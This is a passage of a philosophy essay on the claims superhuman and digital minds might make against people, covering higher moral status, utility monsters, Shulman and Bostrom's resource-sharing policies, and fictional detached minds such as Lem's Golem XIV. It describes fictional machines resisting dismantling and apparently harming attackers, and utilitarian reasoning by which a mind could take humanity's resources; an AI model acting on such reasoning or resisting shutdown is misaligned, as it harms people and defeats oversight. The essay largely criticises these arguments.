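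On the Interests Model, the rescuer should save the superhuman rather than the woman because the superhuman has more to lose. If years of good life were a fair measure of that loss, and if losses to different people could be added up, it would take more than twenty-five people with forty years each to outweigh the superhuman. But if the superhuman had only one year left, the rescuer should save the woman.

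A graded model multiplies what each being has at stake by its status. If the superhuman's interests counted double, its thousand years would outweigh the lives of up to forty-nine people who, like the woman, had forty years left. If it had only one year left, the woman would still take priority, since one year counted twice is much less than forty. A second threshold of moral status, above personhood, could reverse that priority. Most people would save a person with a year to live before a puppy, and a post-person that stood above people as people stand above dogs might have the same priority over the woman. Since the post-person would have less at stake than she does, its priority would come from its higher status.

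### Emergencies and opportunities

Killing someone is harder to justify than choosing whom to leave behind, which is all the pilot has to do. Almost everyone who believes in higher status thinks it would affect when killing is justified. McMahan assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else would save about a thousand others from murderers. He then suggests that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing the person, and that it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 people to justify killing one supra-person. On Buchanan's view, the number should be the same for everyone, while a strict follower of Kant would reject all these killings. McMahan also gives his supra-persons longer and better lives than people have, so part of the difference in his numbers may come from how much more they would lose by dying.

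People might hardly notice higher status if it mattered only in emergencies like these, but Agar fears that it would also matter in what he calls supreme opportunities, when sacrificing someone would bring others a great benefit rather than prevent a disaster. People allow experiments that kill monkeys, but they do not allow doctors to kill a patient for a medical discovery, however valuable. Post-persons might use people to study the diseases of post-persons, and Agar thinks they would also find uses for us that we cannot guess, just as humans have found uses for many things that apes ignore.

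Whether higher status would permit sacrificing a person for a benefit depends on why such a sacrifice is wrong. If it is wrong because a person can reason, people would keep their protection after post-persons arrived, since they could still reason. If it is wrong because nothing ranks above a person, people would lose that protection as soon as something did. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits familiar cases. People feed carrots to rabbits, and they experiment on monkeys to help humans, so differences in status seem to permit sacrifice for benefits as well as in emergencies.

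Agar's evidence is weak because it shows how people treat beings of lower status, when he needs to show how they are morally permitted to treat them. McMahan, for example, thinks the pleasure of eating meat is far too trivial to justify the suffering it causes. Even someone who accepts experiments on monkeys can say that monkeys lack protection because they cannot reason, which would not justify experiments on people. Douglas also suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that the known gaps in status are large, but whether there is another gap above persons is still in doubt.

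### Whether creating post-persons would be wrong

Agar concludes that nobody should risk creating post-persons. He assumes that they would treat ordinary people exactly as people deserve, but he thinks they would be entitled to sacrifice people for good reasons. People could not complain about such sacrifices, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings with such large moral claims. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, we can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them. Agar also doubts that people would share in the benefits of their sacrifice. Monkeys suffer for research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it until every human patient had been treated.

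Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that this comparison is flawed. Monkeys are worse off because of humans partly because humans mistreat them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would mistreat nobody. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only as they should, perhaps compensating them for any harm. Monkeys would not obviously be worse off in that world than in one without humans.

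Douglas adds that losses to ordinary people would not settle whether post-persons should be created. He imagines a god-like observer of a world with animals but no persons. Creating persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich lives, and it is far from clear that the observer should refrain. Post-persons might have richer lives still. If they began as ordinary people, they would also gain from the change, because others would need stronger reasons to sacrifice them. In earlier work Douglas rejects Buchanan's reasons for not worrying about higher status. He suggests instead that enhancement might reduce some people's immunity to justified harm but need not worsen the distribution of immunity across all beings. Even if that is true, it may be little comfort to a person at the bottom of the distribution who has lost protection so that someone else could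 gain it.

Hauskeller denies that it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they had a higher moral status. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) accepts that higher status is possible but disputes that its consequences would be as bad as Agar thinks. Buchanan thinks that people might even benefit. Beings as good as those in DeGrazia's story would presumably help with our problems and respect our wish to run our own lives.

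Sparrow is less hopeful, because he doubts that post-persons would act as morality requires. Humans badly abuse animals whose suffering they admit matters, including apes that have as good a claim to personhood as many human beings. If post-persons treated people the way humans treat animals, people could suffer greatly without losing any moral status. This is a better reason for caution than Agar's, because it doesn't depend on any theory of thresholds.

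### Being owed more and being owed less

Post-persons could be owed more without ordinary people being owed less, though people who worry about post-persons often treat the two as the same complaint. A patient waiting for an operation may lose her place when someone in greater danger arrives. The newcomer is owed more of the surgeon's time that day, so the first patient gets less of it, but the surgeon still may not injure her to help him. If his arrival made injuring her permissible, she would lose a protection as well as her place in the queue.

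A reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011) compares enhancement to population growth. New people reduce everyone's share of resources, but this does not lower anyone's moral status or by itself wrong them. Enhanced beings might likewise reduce what ordinary people could claim without undermining their moral status. The reply seems right about shares, though losing a share can be serious when food or medicine is scarce.

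McMahan's numbers include both kinds of change. If killing one supra-person were justified only when it saved at least 2,000 people, supra-persons would be owed more. A thousand people in danger might then go unrescued, but nobody would gain permission to do anything new to them. If saving 900 supra-persons could justify killing a person, people would be owed less in their dealings with supra-persons. Among themselves, people would keep their old protection, since killing one would still be justified only to save a thousand others, as in Nozick's middle position. Someone could accept the higher figure for supra-persons and reject the lower one for people, because a new being can have a strong claim to life without weakening anyone else's.

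Terrill argues that the existence of post-persons would lower ordinary people's status. He supposes that full moral status is the highest there is and belongs to beings with sophisticated minds. He says human minds would count as rudimentary beside those of post-persons, so people would drop to partial status. But this argument makes a person's protection depend on who else exists. A woman alone on an island would lose part of her right to life when a post-person was born on the other side of the world, though nothing about her had changed. Terrill also assumes that post-persons exist, which is what Buchanan doubts.

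Even if ordinary people had the same moral status as superhumans, they could still be owed less. Douglas points out that one being can be owed more than another because its interests count for more, or because it has more or stronger interests. The Interests Model rules out only the first. The pilot who saved a superhuman and left twenty-four people on a raft to drown did not rank them below it, and she was no more entitled to kill one of them for its benefit than before. She saved it because it had more to lose. A super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, might likewise have a stronger claim to resources because it would benefit more from them.

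## Greater capacity for well-being

A superhuman mind could ask for humanity's land and energy without claiming a higher moral status. Like the superhuman on the raft, it would only have to say that it had more at stake, because it could benefit more from these resources than people could.

### The utility monster and the higher pleasures

The argument is strongest within utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being, or utility, as possible, counting everyone's equally. In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book, Nozick objects to this view by imagining "utility monsters", who always gain enormously more from a sacrifice than other people lose by it. If a monster gets a hundred times as much well-being from each meal as a hungry man does, the monster should get every meal, even if the man starves. The theory seems to require that everyone be sacrificed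 in "the monster's maw", which Nozick finds unacceptable. He adds that people may be "utility devourers" towards animals. Defending eating pigs on the grounds that people gain more than the pigs lose relies on the same reasoning that would justify sacrificing people to the monster.

Nozick's utility monster need not be intelligent, but John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* gives a reason to connect well-being with intellect. Mill argues that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we should rank two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, he thinks the difference in quality makes quantity hardly matter. Few people, he says, would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have.

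Suppose a superhuman mind had pleasures as far above a string quartet as the quartet is above a warm bath. If no number of baths equals the quartet, perhaps no number of human concerts would equal what the mind enjoys. It would not even have to show that it gained more than everyone else lost. But only the mind could have experienced both kinds of pleasure, so its claim would rest on its own testimony. Mill also says that a being with higher faculties needs more to make it happy and can probably suffer more acutely. A mind might therefore be capable of greater happiness than a child with a ball but gain less happiness from each pound spent on it.

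### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider "utility monster" an insulting name and use "super-beneficiary" instead. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. A superhuman mind is a super-beneficiary if a tablet would relieve a thousand times as much pain in it as in a woman with a headache, and a super-patient if the tablet would relieve the same amount of pain in both but the mind's pain matters more. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because their argument then needs to assume only that digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) could have a moral status at least equal to ours.

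"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine routes to superhuman well-being, three of which would work on almost any theory of well-being. Software is easy to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Digital minds could also be cheaper to maintain, since they need no housing and catch no diseases. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. And because computer chips work millions of times faster than neurons fire, a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one year.

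Other routes depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom and satiety that cut human pleasures short, and might also make pleasures stronger than any human has felt. Evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. If well-being is getting what one wants, a digital mind could have wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. It might also want things more strongly than people do, though Shulman and Bostrom admit that the strength of different beings' wants is hard to compare. If well-being includes goods such as friendship, achievement and virtue, a digital mind could keep more and deeper friendships, pursue longer projects, and be morally faultless from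 the start.

The ninth route is size. If minds' well-being grows faster than the resources they need as they get larger, a few giant minds would make the best use of resources. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

None of these routes requires superhuman intelligence. A simple, contented mind running at high speed could be a super-beneficiary. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee well-being, since a brilliant mind that felt and wanted nothing might have none. If tiny minds turned out to be the most efficient at producing well-being, a superhuman mind that accepted this reasoning would have to give up its own resources to them. A mind that wanted only fourteen stars would already have what it wanted, so it would have little basis for claiming anything more.

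### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have us give them everything and let humanity perish as soon as it was no longer useful. Their table compares this policy with two others and includes the view of a total utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of well-being.

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | For a total utilitarian | From an ordinary human perspective |
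|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | No figure | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | No figure |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% or more as desirable as A |

A simple calculation shows where the utilitarian figures come from. Suppose there are a million units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of well-being if people have it and 1,000 if a superhuman mind has it.

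- Policy A produces 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000.
- Policy B produces 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000.
- Policy C produces (999,900 × 1,000) + (100 × 1) = 999,900,100.

Suppose a superhuman mind gets a thousand units of well-being from resources that would give people one. Each transfer from people to the mind then adds 999 units to the total, so someone who wants the largest total never has a reason to stop. The same would be true if the mind were only 1% more efficient than people, as long as each further transfer did it as much good as the last. In practice, people's first loaf of bread does them far more good than their hundredth, so a utilitarian mind might leave them the loaves that keep them alive. But it might take even those if the same energy could sustain 120 times as much digital life.

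For a total utilitarian, Policy C is only about 0.01% worse than the best possible result. It still gives up 99,900 units of well-being so that people can have 100, and a mind that cared only about the total would have no reason to accept that. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise because whoever decides may be wrong about morality, people hold different values, and a bargain is safer than a contest that either side could lose. A superhuman mind that had already won such a contest would have less reason to keep the bargain, and if it were also certain of its ethics, it might have none. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is stopping one side from trampling the other later. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

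The 90% figure for humans is less secure. It relies on the enormous wealth that digital minds would create. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire economy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining how this wealth leads to 90%, and guesses that they assume extra wealth helps people less the more they already have. Such diminishing returns may not be enough. If each tenfold increase in wealth did people the same amount of good, a hundredfold increase would give them only a third of the benefit of a millionfold one. To reach 90%, human well-being would have to level off sooner or the economy grow far more. The post also mentions Bostrom's earlier suggestion that people in such a future might find new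 and expensive ways to live better.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list three possible minimum shares for humanity, from the one they find easiest to defend to the hardest: a fantastically good life for everybody, a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, and around 10% of all resources for humanity as a whole. For eight billion people, the second share would total 0.0008% of resources, which is less than policy C gives them. A 10% share would be a thousand times larger than under policy C and, in the calculation above, would reduce the value a total utilitarian could achieve by nearly a tenth.

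### One mind or many

Copying is probably the surest of the nine routes, but it does not make any single mind a super-beneficiary. As the Arb Research post points out, a billion digital minds could together have a great deal of well-being even if none gets more out of a unit of energy than a person does. Shulman and Bostrom borrow this appeal to numbers from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but not hard to imagine millions of lives.

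In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) gives a reason to share Parfit's doubt about a single life. It would seem foolish to trade fifty more good years for a coin flip between a hundred good years and instant death. A hundred years therefore seem less than twice as good as fifty, perhaps because fifty are enough to finish the projects that matter most to us. If so, a mind that lived for thousands of years would not gain thousands of times as much as someone who lived for one.

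If only total well-being matters, it makes no difference whether that well-being belongs to one mind or a billion. The number of minds matters a great deal if claims belong to individuals, because each of the billion would then have a claim equal to a villager's. Even equal claims could ruin the villager, since Shulman and Bostrom warn that if a state paid everyone, human or digital, the same basic income, the payment might fall below what a human needs to stay alive. The Arb Research post replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many states pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people think this wrongs anyone else.

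A single superhuman mind could also enlarge its claim at will by copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit this, so they could fairly limit copying too. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, the mind could claim nothing for copies that did not yet exist, but it could still ask for more hardware to run faster, because that would benefit an existing mind. However, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell where one artificial moral patient ends and another begins, so if a mind ran on a million machines at once, we would first have to decide whether to count it as one claimant or a million.

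### Comparing well-being across minds

The factor of 1,000 in the sum is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Browning reports in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons* that animal welfare science has no established method for comparing welfare even between animal species. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2024) expect comparisons between humans and artificial minds to be harder still, because we can't rely on shared biology as we do when we guess what a limping dog feels. They use an elephant and an ant to show that a comparison requires knowing how widely each one's feelings range. An elephant a tenth of the way to its worst state is worse off than an ant halfway to its own if the elephant's feelings range a hundred times as widely, but better off if the two ranges are equal.

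Fischer and Sebo think rough comparisons may eventually be possible, partly because an artificial mind, unlike an ant, could describe its experiences. But a mind asking for humanity's resources would have a motive to exaggerate those experiences. The essay *increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* argues that we can compare similar beings fairly closely, but that the range of reasonable comparisons widens or becomes unlimited as beings become more different. The Arb Research post suggests that the most intense pleasure possible is probably the same for every conscious mind. If so, a superhuman mind could gain more than people only in other ways, such as by living faster or on fewer resources.

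Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in fields such as philosophy, AI and forecasting. They asked what share of digital well-being, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for well-being. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Some experts doubted that the comparison made sense, or thought that more intelligence might bring finer distinctions without proportionally more happiness. Others replied that humans may already have a vastly greater capacity for well-being than insects. The low figure is only weak evidence that such minds are impossible, because some experts just thought that ten years was too soon or that nobody would have a commercial reason to build them.

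A superhuman mind that took these doubts seriously could not justify taking people's resources by a calculation it was unable to do. It could still recognize that hunger is bad for people and leave them enough to eat.

### Priority to the worse off

Utilitarians are indifferent to how well off the recipient of a gain is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Their view would protect people from losing out to a happy superhuman mind, but perhaps not soon. Suppose that the weight of a gain is inversely proportional to the recipient's level of well-being, and that a person is at level 10 and the mind at level 1,000. The mind's gains then count for a hundredth as much as the person's. If the mind gains 1,000 times as much from each unit of resources, its claim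 is still ten times as strong. The next unit would go to the person only once the mind had risen above level 10,000.

If the mind were miserable, giving priority to the worse off would favour it over people. Chappell imagines an immortal being in constant agony, and supposes that whatever would spare a person a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If some resources belonged to nobody, he thinks it would be plausible to give them all to this being. He infers that it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's, and that Nozick's monster may repel us mainly because it is already well off. Chappell credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with a problem for prioritarians, who might have to impose great harms on everyone else to give the slightest relief to one being that was far worse off.

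The philosopher Luca Stroppa wants to avoid what he calls the Monstrous Conclusion, that for any population there is a better one containing only one individual. He defends a form of prioritarianism in which each further gain in an individual's well-being adds less moral value, so that the total value of that individual's well-being approaches a limit but never reaches it. A mind that accepted this view could not justify replacing humanity with itself merely by becoming happier.

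### Rights as limits

Nozick responds to the utility monster by arguing that there are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of his book, quotes his justification that each person is separate and has only one life. The monster's joy therefore does not benefit the man who starved to produce it.

Nozick uses "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" to name the common view that we may sacrifice animals, but not people, for the benefit of others. He suspects that this view makes animals too subordinate if people always gain more than the animals lose. A superhuman mind could adopt the same view with people in the place of animals, and if it were a super-beneficiary, it could nearly always justify sacrificing them.

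A mind that extended full rights to people would leave them what they already own. According to Shulman and Bostrom, rights-based theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but not required, and taking other people's as wrong. Such rights give people no particular claim to what nobody owns yet, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to lie in outer space. People might claim a right to favour their own kind, as states favour their own citizens, but a superhuman mind could claim the same right. It could also respect everyone's property and still leave people who had only their labour to sell without enough to eat. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from digital workers could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be less than a human being can live on.

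## Withdrawal and indifference

Unlike John, who wants an island, or Nozick's utility monster, which wants every meal, a superhuman mind might want nothing that people have. It could spend its time on mathematics or meditation and rarely notice people. Such a mind would break no rule against killing or stealing, so it could do wrong only if beings with great knowledge and power have a duty to help. The fictional minds that keep to themselves have very different reasons for not helping.

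### Victor Stott

Victor Stott, the prodigy of Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, is a cricketer's son. At four and a half he begins visiting the library of Henry Challis, a landowner and anthropologist. He reads a large dictionary in two days and the *Encyclopædia Britannica* in three weeks, and calls it all "elementary". Then he talks for about six hours, explaining where the world came from and how it will end. Challis understands only a fraction, and his secretary less. Victor asks whether there is anyone else of his kind. Challis says no, and Victor never speaks of his theory again.

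His detachment therefore begins with a failed attempt to share what he knows. Challis finds the part he understands so appalling that he lets himself forget it. He decides that people need mystery and would have no reason to go on living if they knew everything. In an essay for Literary Hub, Ted Chiang calls this outcome a kind of "cognitive heat death" and doubts that any scientist believes in it. Stapledon's young John gives up mathematics because "You can't suck the same piece of sugar for ever", but he then moves on to another interest.

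Victor also fails to help people in ways that wouldn't require them to follow a theory of the universe. When an education committee tests him on square roots and atomic weights, he answers at once, so he could presumably have answered a doctor's questions too, but he never offers to. Challis thinks that Victor has no idea how other people feel, and that they are like geese and hens to him, to be scared out of his way. Victor is neither cruel nor vain, and he deals with people when he has a use for them, as when he accepts the narrator as a companion on his walks. If Challis is right, Victor is indifferent partly because he is incapable of understanding how others feel, which makes it harder to blame him. He is also only a child. He drowns in a pond at about seven, and the narrator is certain that someone held him down.

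### Golem XIV and Honest Annie

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagines a mind that explains itself at length and then withdraws. Golem XIV is the last in a series of computers that the Pentagon builds to plan its wars. When officers first involve it in preparing nuclear attacks, it announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and it doesn't give way when they threaten to dismantle it. By then the programme has cost $276 billion and produced, as one character puts it, a set of philosophers. The Pentagon lends Golem to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it lectures on humanity and on itself. The instructions for new visitors, reproduced on Lem.pl, warn that Golem has no personality or character in any sense that people could grasp intuitively.

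Irving Creve, the fictional scientist who introduces the lectures, believes the only trait Golem shares with people is curiosity. He thinks humanity is in no danger from such machines, since Golem does not care about power. A few hours after a lecture, Golem draws extra electricity for nine minutes and then falls silent for good. A second machine, Honest Annie, which stopped answering people soon after it was built, shuts down at the same time. A colleague of Creve's believes they left to seek a higher form of intelligence, though he admits they may have destroyed themselves in the attempt.

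By this colleague's account, Golem had two reasons for not doing more for people. It thought that helping people who resist help was pointless, and that using force to improve humanity would be as senseless as using force to solve a geometry problem. It also thought that knowledge is worthless to people who are not ready for it. Alchemists, for example, could not have built a nuclear reactor even if they had learned quantum mechanics. This is a good reason not to hand over a whole science, but a poor reason to withhold what the science can produce, since an alchemist with pneumonia could have taken an antibiotic without knowing any biochemistry.

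Honest Annie gives a reason to doubt Creve's reassurance. A group of extremists tries several times to blow up both machines. The brakes of their truck jam, a radio transmitter fails, two of them catch meningitis, others suffer burns, and finally four die when their dynamite explodes. Creve's colleague suspects that Annie caused these events, and compares her to a man who chases flies away from his desk and swats the ones that return, without asking what they want. Annie could plead self-defence, since the group did mean to destroy her, but the colleague's comparison implies that she would not have checked whether they were dangerous. A mind with no interest in people has no reason to seek them out and harm them, but it has no reason to spare them when they get in its way.

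Lem did not mean Golem to be a model. According to the literary scholar Stanisław Bereś, in *The Massachusetts Monster*, he thought of the novel as a purgative for human conceit. In a comment on the novel, Lem agrees with much of what Golem says about the accidental origin of humanity. He rejects its view that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant, and its advice that human beings should leave their humanity behind. He describes himself as a misanthrope, though less of one than Golem, and asks readers to take its parting from humanity with tongue in cheek. The views he rejects make Golem's departure cold. A mind that kept the principle of loving one's neighbour might still have left, but it would probably have asked first whether people needed its help.

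### Greco and Reynolds

In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), Leon Greco nearly drowns in a frozen lake, and doctors repair his brain with an experimental hormone. Further doses make him superhuman. He learns skills in two or three tries, watches his own mind at work, and wants only to find and comprehend ever larger patterns. Another patient, Reynolds, has gained similar powers from the same drug and plans to save the world with them. Greco sees the difference between them as his own love of beauty against Reynolds's love of humanity. They admire each other, but their plans conflict and they fight. Reynolds wins by planting memories in Greco's mind. When Greco hears the word "understand", the memories combine into a thought that destroys him.

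Both men took the same hormone, so it cannot explain why one cares about people and the other does not. The essay *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* points out that Greco was a solitary thinker who looked down on his professors before the accident, and that the hormone only increased his arrogance. His detachment may therefore be an old habit that he now has the power to indulge.

The same essay suggests a defence of Greco. If understanding were infinitely good, a world in which he succeeded might be the best one possible. But infinite value would justify far more than withdrawal. It would allow him to sacrifice any number of people for a slightly better theory, as Raskolnikov would have let Newton do. Greco's project could also do harm. His brain cannot support the kind of mind he wants, so he plans to release a burst of new theories and inventions that will lead society to develop the technology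 he needs. Billions of people would have to live with the results, good or bad, and none of it would be for their sake. People have reason to fear Reynolds too, because he intends to manage their affairs and deal with any assistant who becomes a threat, but at least their welfare is part of his plan.

### Contemplatives and Doctor Manhattan

Adlan and Langatse, the two contemplatives in *Odd John*, have a more attractive reason for standing apart. They think a mind can do nothing better than contemplate the universe. They do not despise those who choose otherwise, and they share what they have learned with John. They also have a practical reason to keep quiet, since staying hidden may protect a supernormal's life. John puts his colony's chance of surviving at less than one in a million, because he expects ordinary people to find it and destroy it.

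The belief that contemplation is the best activity does not show that a person may do nothing else. A monk can believe that prayer is more important than swimming and still stop praying to pull someone out of a river.

Doctor Manhattan, in Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), is a physicist named Jon Osterman until an accident in 1959 destroys his body. He rebuilds it, and afterward he can rearrange matter at will and experiences past, present and future at once. People gradually stop mattering to him. In Vietnam he watches a colleague, the Comedian, shoot a pregnant woman, and the Comedian points out that Manhattan could have turned the gun to steam. When his girlfriend asks why he did not save President Kennedy, he says that he can't prevent the future, because for him it is already happening.

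This is a weak excuse. The future he sees includes his own behaviour, which depends on what he cares about. If he had cared more about Kennedy, he might have foreseen himself stopping the bullet. The comic may mean that he has no control over what he does, in which case we should pity him rather than blame him. But he can respond to reasons. After he moves to Mars, his former lover Laurie asks him to prevent a nuclear war. At first he tells her that life is "a highly overrated phenomenon", but he changes his mind when he realises how unlikely it was that her parents would get together and have her.

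Manhattan's new reason for valuing human life, its improbability, is an odd one. A particular arrangement of sand on a Martian dune is also wildly improbable, and nobody has a duty to protect it. Laurie's life matters mainly because of what it is like for her and what she would lose by dying, but Manhattan values people for their rarity, as a collector values a stamp. He returns too late to save millions of people in New York, kills a man to keep the truth about their deaths secret, and leaves for another galaxy, where he thinks he might create some human life.

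### Plato's return to the cave

In Book VII of the *Republic*, Plato considers whether the wise may withdraw. He imagines prisoners who have spent their lives chained in a cave, mistaking shadows on a wall for reality. One gets free, climbs out and eventually sees the sun, which stands for knowledge of the good. He would much rather stay outside than go back to people who may laugh at him or even kill him. Socrates says philosophers feel the same and would happily spend their lives studying, as if they had already reached the Isles of the Blessed.

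Socrates says that in an ideal city the founders must not allow this. His friend Glaucon objects that it would be unjust to give philosophers a worse life when they could have a better one. Socrates' answer (519 to 520, in the standard numbering) has four main steps:

1. The law aims at the happiness of the whole city and not of one class within it.
2. The city has raised and educated its philosophers for its own sake as well as theirs.
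3. Because they have seen the truth, they will understand the shadows far better than the prisoners do, once their eyes adjust to the dark.
4. So it is just to require them to take turns going back down to govern.

Socrates answers Glaucon in the second step, where he contrasts these philosophers with those in other cities, who grow up without any help from the government. Those philosophers owe nobody for their upbringing, so they may reasonably decline to share in the city's work. Earlier in the dialogue he compares such a philosopher to a traveller who shelters behind a wall during a dust storm and is content if he can avoid doing wrong himself.

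The duty Plato describes is also limited. His philosophers spend most of their later years in study, serve only when their turn comes, and regard ruling as necessary rather than splendid. A superhuman mind with the same duty could spend most of its time on its own interests. It might not even have to interrupt them to serve, since Greco can design a hologram while chatting with a friend, and one of Golem's hosts thinks it uses only a tiny part of itself to talk to people.

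Some of the fictional minds fit Plato's two groups better than others. Victor refuses every teacher, and the people of the village where he was born are so hostile that his mother takes him away. He owes those villagers nothing for his education. But he learns from Challis's books, which thousands of people wrote, and eats the bread and butter that Challis's servants bring him. Doctor Manhattan is an ordinary citizen with an ordinary education until he is about thirty. The accident that gives him his powers does not cancel whatever he already owed.

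### What a mind owes its makers

Creating a mind is a poor basis for claiming a debt from it, although Plato's argument may seem to give humanity a strong claim on any mind it creates. Golem would not exist without American taxpayers, while a superhuman visitor from another star would owe people nothing for its origin. But a couple who have a son because they need a farmhand cannot later tell him that he owes them a lifetime of ploughing. Similarly, Golem does no wrong in refusing to plan nuclear attacks, even though its makers wanted it to. People who bring a dependent being into existence usually owe it more than it owes them, because they alone chose to create it.

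Creve goes further and denies that people created Golem. He says the laws of the material world created it, and people only detected those laws. But the same reasoning would imply that parents do not create their children, because they did not invent the laws of biology.

Caring for a mind creates a stronger claim on it than building it does. When someone in the Pentagon ordered soldiers to dismantle Golem, the guards refused to let them in, and sympathetic members of Congress later saved it. MIT gave it power and rebuilt the roof above it when it asked for better shielding from cosmic rays. Golem could fairly feel that it owed these people something, and its years of lectures may have been enough to meet that obligation. It is harder to show that Golem owes humanity as a whole anything, since some people protected it, others tried to bomb it, and most did neither.

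Victor owes most to his mother, Ellen Mary. She sews him a waterproof from one of her old garments. When she goes to the library to bring him home, she sometimes stands for hours at the open window watching him read, and he gives no sign of knowing she is there. When she asks the narrator to accompany Victor on his walks, she mentions twice that her son hardly ever speaks to her, and after his death she loses her sanity. A few words a day would have taken him almost no effort and meant a great deal to her. He owed her those words because of their relationship, and a stranger with his intellect would not have owed them.

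Debts of this kind affect how much a mind should be willing to give up. A daughter may have to leave her job for a month to nurse her sick father, which nobody would expect of his neighbour. But if he fell into a canal, the neighbour would have to throw him a rope, just as she would.

### A cure at trivial cost

Peter Singer gives the best-known defence of this duty of easy rescue in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), an essay about refugees from East Bengal. He argues that if he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning in it, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. His principle is that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He adds that it makes no difference how far away the victim is or whether other people could also help.

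Suppose a superhuman mind, while working on something else, notices how to cure a disease that kills 100,000 children a year, and could send the formula to a hospital in one second. Plato's argument would support asking for the formula in return if people had raised and educated the mind, but Plato would let it keep silent if it had grown up on its own. Singer's principle requires it to send the formula in either case. This seems right, because a dying child's claim to help should not depend on whether people educated the mind.

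A small effort to help people may seem larger to a superhuman mind. Creve says that Golem can think up to 400,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do as much thinking in one second as a person does in four and a half days, and an hour-long meeting with doctors would feel like forty-five years. That is a good reason to send a written note instead of attending the meeting, but not to send nothing, since most people would condemn a scientist who could end a disease by giving up a long weekend but refused.

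Critics often complain that Singer's principle asks too much. There is always another child to save, so a person who followed it might have to give away most of what she has. This complaint is weaker when made on behalf of a superhuman mind. If each cure took one second, ten thousand of them would take less than three hours. John could at least say that preventing a war would use up the abilities he needed for his own work. The mind in this example would hardly notice the interruption, though bigger tasks, such as running every hospital in the world, might take much more effort.

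Adlan and Langatse could say that rescuing others would not be easy for them, because revealing themselves might get them killed. Singer's principle would allow them to weigh that risk. But they could still help in secret. If they were able to find a cure for a disease, they could probably find a way to publish it anonymously.

A defender of withdrawal might say that nobody has a right to another's help, and that failing to cure a disease is not the same as causing it. The law partly reflects this view. A stranger who watches a child drown usually commits no crime in England, though he may in France. But an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. Kant, who unlike Singer did not base morality on results, imagines a prosperous man who takes nothing from others and wishes them no harm, but does not care to help them. Kant grants that humanity could survive if everyone lived like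 this, but thinks the man cannot want it to be a universal law, because he may some day need help himself.

Kant's argument applies to any mind that might someday need help, and even a superhuman mind could not easily be certain that it never would. Honest Annie is the only being that seems to impress Golem, and Golem hopes to reach a higher level of intelligence. If Golem got stuck on the way, it would need help from a more intelligent being. Singer's argument, however, does not depend on what the rescuer may need later, since the rescuer should save the child in the pond even though that child will probably never save anyone's life.

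The duty of rescue applies only to moral agents, so Golem can be blamed for keeping a cure to itself only if it can act for moral reasons. Its behaviour suggests that it can, at least in part. It refuses to plan a war, and in its last lecture it hints at how dangerous Annie is, apparently to let people know that she will not treat them like flies. A mind that can offer such reassurance could presumably also see why somebody might want a cure.

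### Leaving people alone

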